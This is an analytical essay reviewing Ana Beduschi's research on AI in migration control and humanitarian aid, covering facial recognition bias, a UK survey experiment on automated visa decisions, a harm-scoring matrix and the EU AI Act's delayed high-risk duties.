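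Governments can use the same forecast to prepare for arrivals or to prevent them, as Beduschi had already pointed out for big data in 2018. If a government expects more families or unaccompanied children, it can open suitable places for them in time, and so avoid the inhuman reception conditions that breach human rights treaties. But states already try to prevent arrivals through visa rules, penalties for transport companies and interceptions at sea, and Beduschi warns that AI could strengthen all of these measures.

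She also predicts an "AI divide" between states with the technology and those without it. Richer states already set the global agenda on migration, and AI could extend their lead. International organisations could help other states catch up, but might also spread the priorities of the leading states. This is the most speculative part of the article. Her own examples of automation include Bangladesh, Nepal and Malaysia, and she accepts that countries such as Brazil could gain influence by developing AI.

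She is more concrete about errors. Dialect software trained on too few speakers from an ethnic minority could put that minority at a disadvantage. Border records can count one person who crosses three times as three migrants. If one system's output feeds another, any mistake in it spreads. Officials may miss the mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer. At worst, a state could detain someone it has mistaken for a terrorist, or deport someone to face torture because a software risk assessment was too low.

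Beduschi therefore wants states to assess the effects on human rights, and to require checks by suppliers when buying a system. Her Geneva Academy briefing, *Human Rights and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes public procurement as a way to regulate AI. Procurement partly makes up for the fact that human rights treaties don't bind companies, because purchase contracts do.

One of her examples is now out of date. UK law let the authorities withhold several data protection rights in the interests of immigration control, and in 2019 the High Court upheld this exemption. Beduschi took the ruling as a sign of how much restriction of these rights the UK would tolerate. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2021.

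She later wrote a chapter on AI with Marie McAuliffe for the *World Migration Report 2022*, published by the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM). In *Artificial intelligence and migration* (2025), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the Finnish politician Petri Honkonen cites her warning about blind reliance on AI. He also cites her on the UN refugee agency's biometric and cash systems, which he presents as making aid more efficient. When Beduschi described those systems in 2020, she immediately warned that hackers might target them and that they could exclude people from protection.

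### When should aid agencies use AI?

In *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* (2022), written for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Beduschi considers when AI can safely support humanitarian work. She judges this by the "do no harm" principle, under which an intervention must not create or worsen risks for the people it affects.

Beduschi finds possible uses for AI before, during and after a crisis. The UN refugee agency's Project Jetson forecasts displacement in Somalia from data such as river levels and market prices. Other UN bodies use AI to map flooded areas from satellite images. The Red Cross uses facial recognition to help refugees find missing relatives.

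Such tools work better in some settings than in others. Mapping seems to work well after natural disasters, but in a war good data is scarcer and disinformation can corrupt it. Forecasts based on the past can fail when conditions change. Most AI models were of little use to doctors during the COVID-19 pandemic, and studies of Ebola outbreaks in West Africa found that big data was sometimes less effective than investment in public health.

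Beduschi's firmest rule is that agencies should not use facial recognition in decisions that are essential to delivering aid while the technology remains inaccurate for people with darker skin. If an agency uses it as the only proof of identity, an error could leave someone without food or medical care. As with digital identity, people who need aid cannot easily refuse to give their data. Agencies should tell people what data they collect, how long they keep it and who will see it. People also need a way to challenge decisions, including complaints procedures for those who cannot afford to go to court.

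Beduschi adds that an assessment may show that an agency should use no technology, even when it is available. This is compatible with the duty to use big data that she proposed in 2018, because that duty applied only if it was reasonable to think the data was the most effective way to protect migrants' lives.

### What do people want from automated permit decisions?

Beduschi wrote *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath et al., 2023) with Laszlo Horvath, Oliver James and Susan Banducci. They tested how much human involvement, a common safeguard in proposals for automated decisions, matters to the public. Beduschi contributed to the concept and the writing, and Horvath did the statistical analysis.

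They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary randomly and independently. This lets researchers estimate a feature's effect by comparing how often people choose options with and without it.

The sample was 2,143 people in the UK, surveyed in December 2019. Everyone saw five pairs of imaginary systems for deciding work visas, and then five pairs for residents' parking permits. In one version of the parking task officials had little discretion, and in the other they had a lot. A display error affected 185 people, so the visa results come from the other 1,958. The main effects for visas were:

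| Change to the visa system | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 99% accuracy instead of 80% | +18 |
| 90% accuracy instead of 80% | +8 |
| Cost of £1,000 per application instead of £10 | −20 |
| Cost of £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 |
| No appeal | −9 |
| Developed by a private company instead of the government | −5 |
| Human makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 |
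| No information available about how the algorithm works | −3 |

People preferred more human involvement, but accuracy, cost and the right to appeal mattered much more. The researchers had also expected human involvement to make people more forgiving of faults such as low accuracy, but found little evidence of this. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people seemed to prefer no more than 25% human involvement, though the evidence for that is weak.

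The experiment provides little evidence about whether people want AI in migration decisions at all, because every option included it. It covered work visas but not asylum claims, where a mistake can be fatal. Respondents were judging a system that would mostly apply to other people, and the public could accept a system that treats migrants unfairly. The cost result is hard to interpret because the article describes the cost as a charge to the applicant, while the sample visa screen shows it as a cost to the government. The survey took place almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed.

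### Three parts of transparency

By June 2026 the World Economic Forum (2026) could describe AI as already embedded in visa processing, identity checks, border management and returns. Governments don't always admit to using it. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in international migration management* (2025), published in the IOM's journal *Migration Policy Practice*, Beduschi argues that they should. She takes a definition of transparency from management research and applies its three parts to migration:

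- **Disclosure** means promptly sharing relevant information. A state should acknowledge that it uses AI, but may withhold details that would endanger national security or reveal migrants' personal information.
- **Clarity** means explaining in plain language which systems the state uses, what for, and how far humans are involved.
- **Accuracy** means keeping the information correct and up to date. It need not be complete or technical.

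Beduschi gives Australia as an example of a state that has disclosed its use of AI. Its government uses AI to identify possible visa fraud, and generative AI to summarise large volumes of documents. But her source is a response to a freedom of information request, so this is a fairly weak form of disclosure.

The 2023 experiment that Beduschi cites gives only weak support to her claim that transparency increases public acceptance of AI. Transparency had one of the smallest effects in the visa task, and the feature tested was whether people could ask how the algorithm works. All the participants already knew that the system used AI. Her argument about accountability is stronger, since a migrant can hardly challenge a computer's role in a decision without knowing that it had one.

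### Scoring the risk of harm

In the second half of the paper, Beduschi turns "do no harm" into a method for governments and divides harm into three levels. Individual harm includes breaches of privacy and lost opportunities. Community harm includes greater inequality and aid sent to the wrong places. Systemic harm affects institutions, for example when officials rely too heavily on AI, base policy on flawed predictions or lose public trust.

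To compare risks, officials score how likely a harm is, from 1 (rare) to 5 (very likely), and how serious it would be, from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (severe). They then multiply the two numbers. A result of 1–4 is low, 5–9 medium, 10–15 high and 16–25 extreme.

In her worked example, a state uses facial recognition to verify migrants' identities. She rates the likelihood of errors for people with darker skin at 3 or 4. If there is no other way to prove identity, she rates the impact at 5, because people could lose access to services and suffer discrimination. If the state also offers manual checks or review by a caseworker, she lowers the impact to 1 or 2, although the software is just as likely to make mistakes.

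| Use of facial recognition | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Level on her scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 3 or 4 | 5 | 15 or 20 | High or extreme |
| With alternative checks | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 3 to 8 | Low or medium |

Beduschi calls both 15 and 20 "extreme", although 15 is only "high" on her own scale. A bigger problem is that the scores depend on judgement. If officials thought the alternative checks reduced the impact only to 3, the result would be 9 or 12, which is medium or high. They might have good reason to think so. Beduschi warned in her 2020 article that officials tend to trust machines, so a caseworker might confirm the software's mistake. People with darker skin could also face extra checks and longer waits, even if they all eventually proved their identity.

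The matrix doesn't set a score at which a state must stop using a system. It is also more permissive than her 2022 rule for aid agencies, since it lets a state use inaccurate facial recognition if other checks are available. The draft resolution in Honkonen's report is stricter and calls for a ban on emotion recognition, automated credibility assessments, and risk profiling by nationality or ethnicity.

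Her evidence on skin tone is also indirect. She cites a 2022 study of robots and a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that tested software for classifying faces as male or female, which is a different task from verifying identity.

Official tests come closer. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that algorithms comparing border-crossing photographs generally failed more often to match two pictures of the same person if that person was born in Africa or the Caribbean. In December 2025 the UK government published tests of a facial search tool used by police. At one setting, the tool wrongly suggested a match for 5.5% of black people, 4.0% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people. These results support Beduschi's concern, but error rates vary widely between products and settings, so a government would need to test its own system before choosing between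 a 3 and a 4.

### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some risk assessment compulsory. It classes many AI systems used in migration, asylum and border control as high-risk, including those used to assess evidence or the risk a person poses, help examine applications, or identify people. Suppliers and the authorities that use these systems have duties on data quality, risk management and impact assessment.

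A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk label if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Beduschi expects that generative AI used for such tasks will usually be exempt. She doesn't mention that a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

The list also leaves out the verification of travel documents. An airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it resembles Beduschi's example. Her voluntary matrix could be useful for such gates.

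The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for migration systems is 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. For AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. In the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU lawmakers say they postponed the duties because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

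Older systems may have even longer to comply. The original Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reported that the proposed amendment would keep that date. The original Act also set a deadline of the end of 2030 for AI components of the EU's large migration databases, such as the fingerprint database Eurodac.

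Beduschi argues that human rights law still applies where AI legislation has gaps. Even when a national security exception covers a system, states must respect privacy and avoid discrimination under the European Convention on Human Rights. The delay makes this argument more important. But courts usually rule after someone has been harmed, while the Act's duties should catch problems before a system is used.

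### Critics of AI at the border

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, Rinaldi and Teo (2025) argue that research on the subject focuses too much on privacy, data protection and discrimination. They cite Beduschi's 2020 article, which covers all three but also discusses accountability and relations between states.

Their first concern is freedom of thought. Software that infers a traveller's intentions from their face or voice can make them a suspect for what they are supposedly thinking, before they have done anything. They also argue that AI disempowers individuals, whom human rights law exists to protect, partly because people cannot contest a decision that comes without reasons. They add that AI supports a two-tier system in which migrants have weaker rights than citizens, which undermines human dignity. They acknowledge that the EU has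 only tested emotion recognition at its borders, so some of their argument concerns possible future harm.

Fathallah (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, criticises border AI more fundamentally, arguing that it involves taking data from people who can hardly refuse, predicting their movements so that states can intercept them, and testing unproven tools on migrants. Fathallah also argues that the AI Act largely fails to address these harms. For example, its limits on surveillance in publicly accessible spaces don't cover border zones, and border authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

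The Act lists assessments of individual migrants as high-risk, so Fathallah goes too far in saying that it also plays down their risks. The criticism is fairer for forecasts of migration flows, which the Act does not list. Beduschi has proposed using AI to analyse interviews with migrants and predict "people's intentions to migrate", a phrase that Fathallah quotes in criticising such forecasts. Beduschi wanted richer evidence than statistics alone can provide, and had already warned that states could use forecasts to block arrivals. The two disagree mainly about whether the harm comes from the technology itself or from how states use it.

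Beduschi doesn't discuss either article in her 2025 paper, which is the newest of her works listed by KM4S, a Canadian website on migrant settlement. The best reply in her work is her 2022 argument that a technology's availability is no reason to use it. In the 2025 paper, she also counts "techno-solutionism", a preference for AI over simpler measures that work better, as a systemic harm. Someone making an honest assessment under her framework could therefore conclude that a state should not use AI at all.

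But she gave the 2022 advice to aid agencies, whose purpose is to help the people affected. A border force may want fewer arrivals and could count interceptions as a benefit. The 2025 paper leaves the scoring to states and doesn't require an outside assessor. The independent evaluations that Honkonen's report recommends would address part of this problem.
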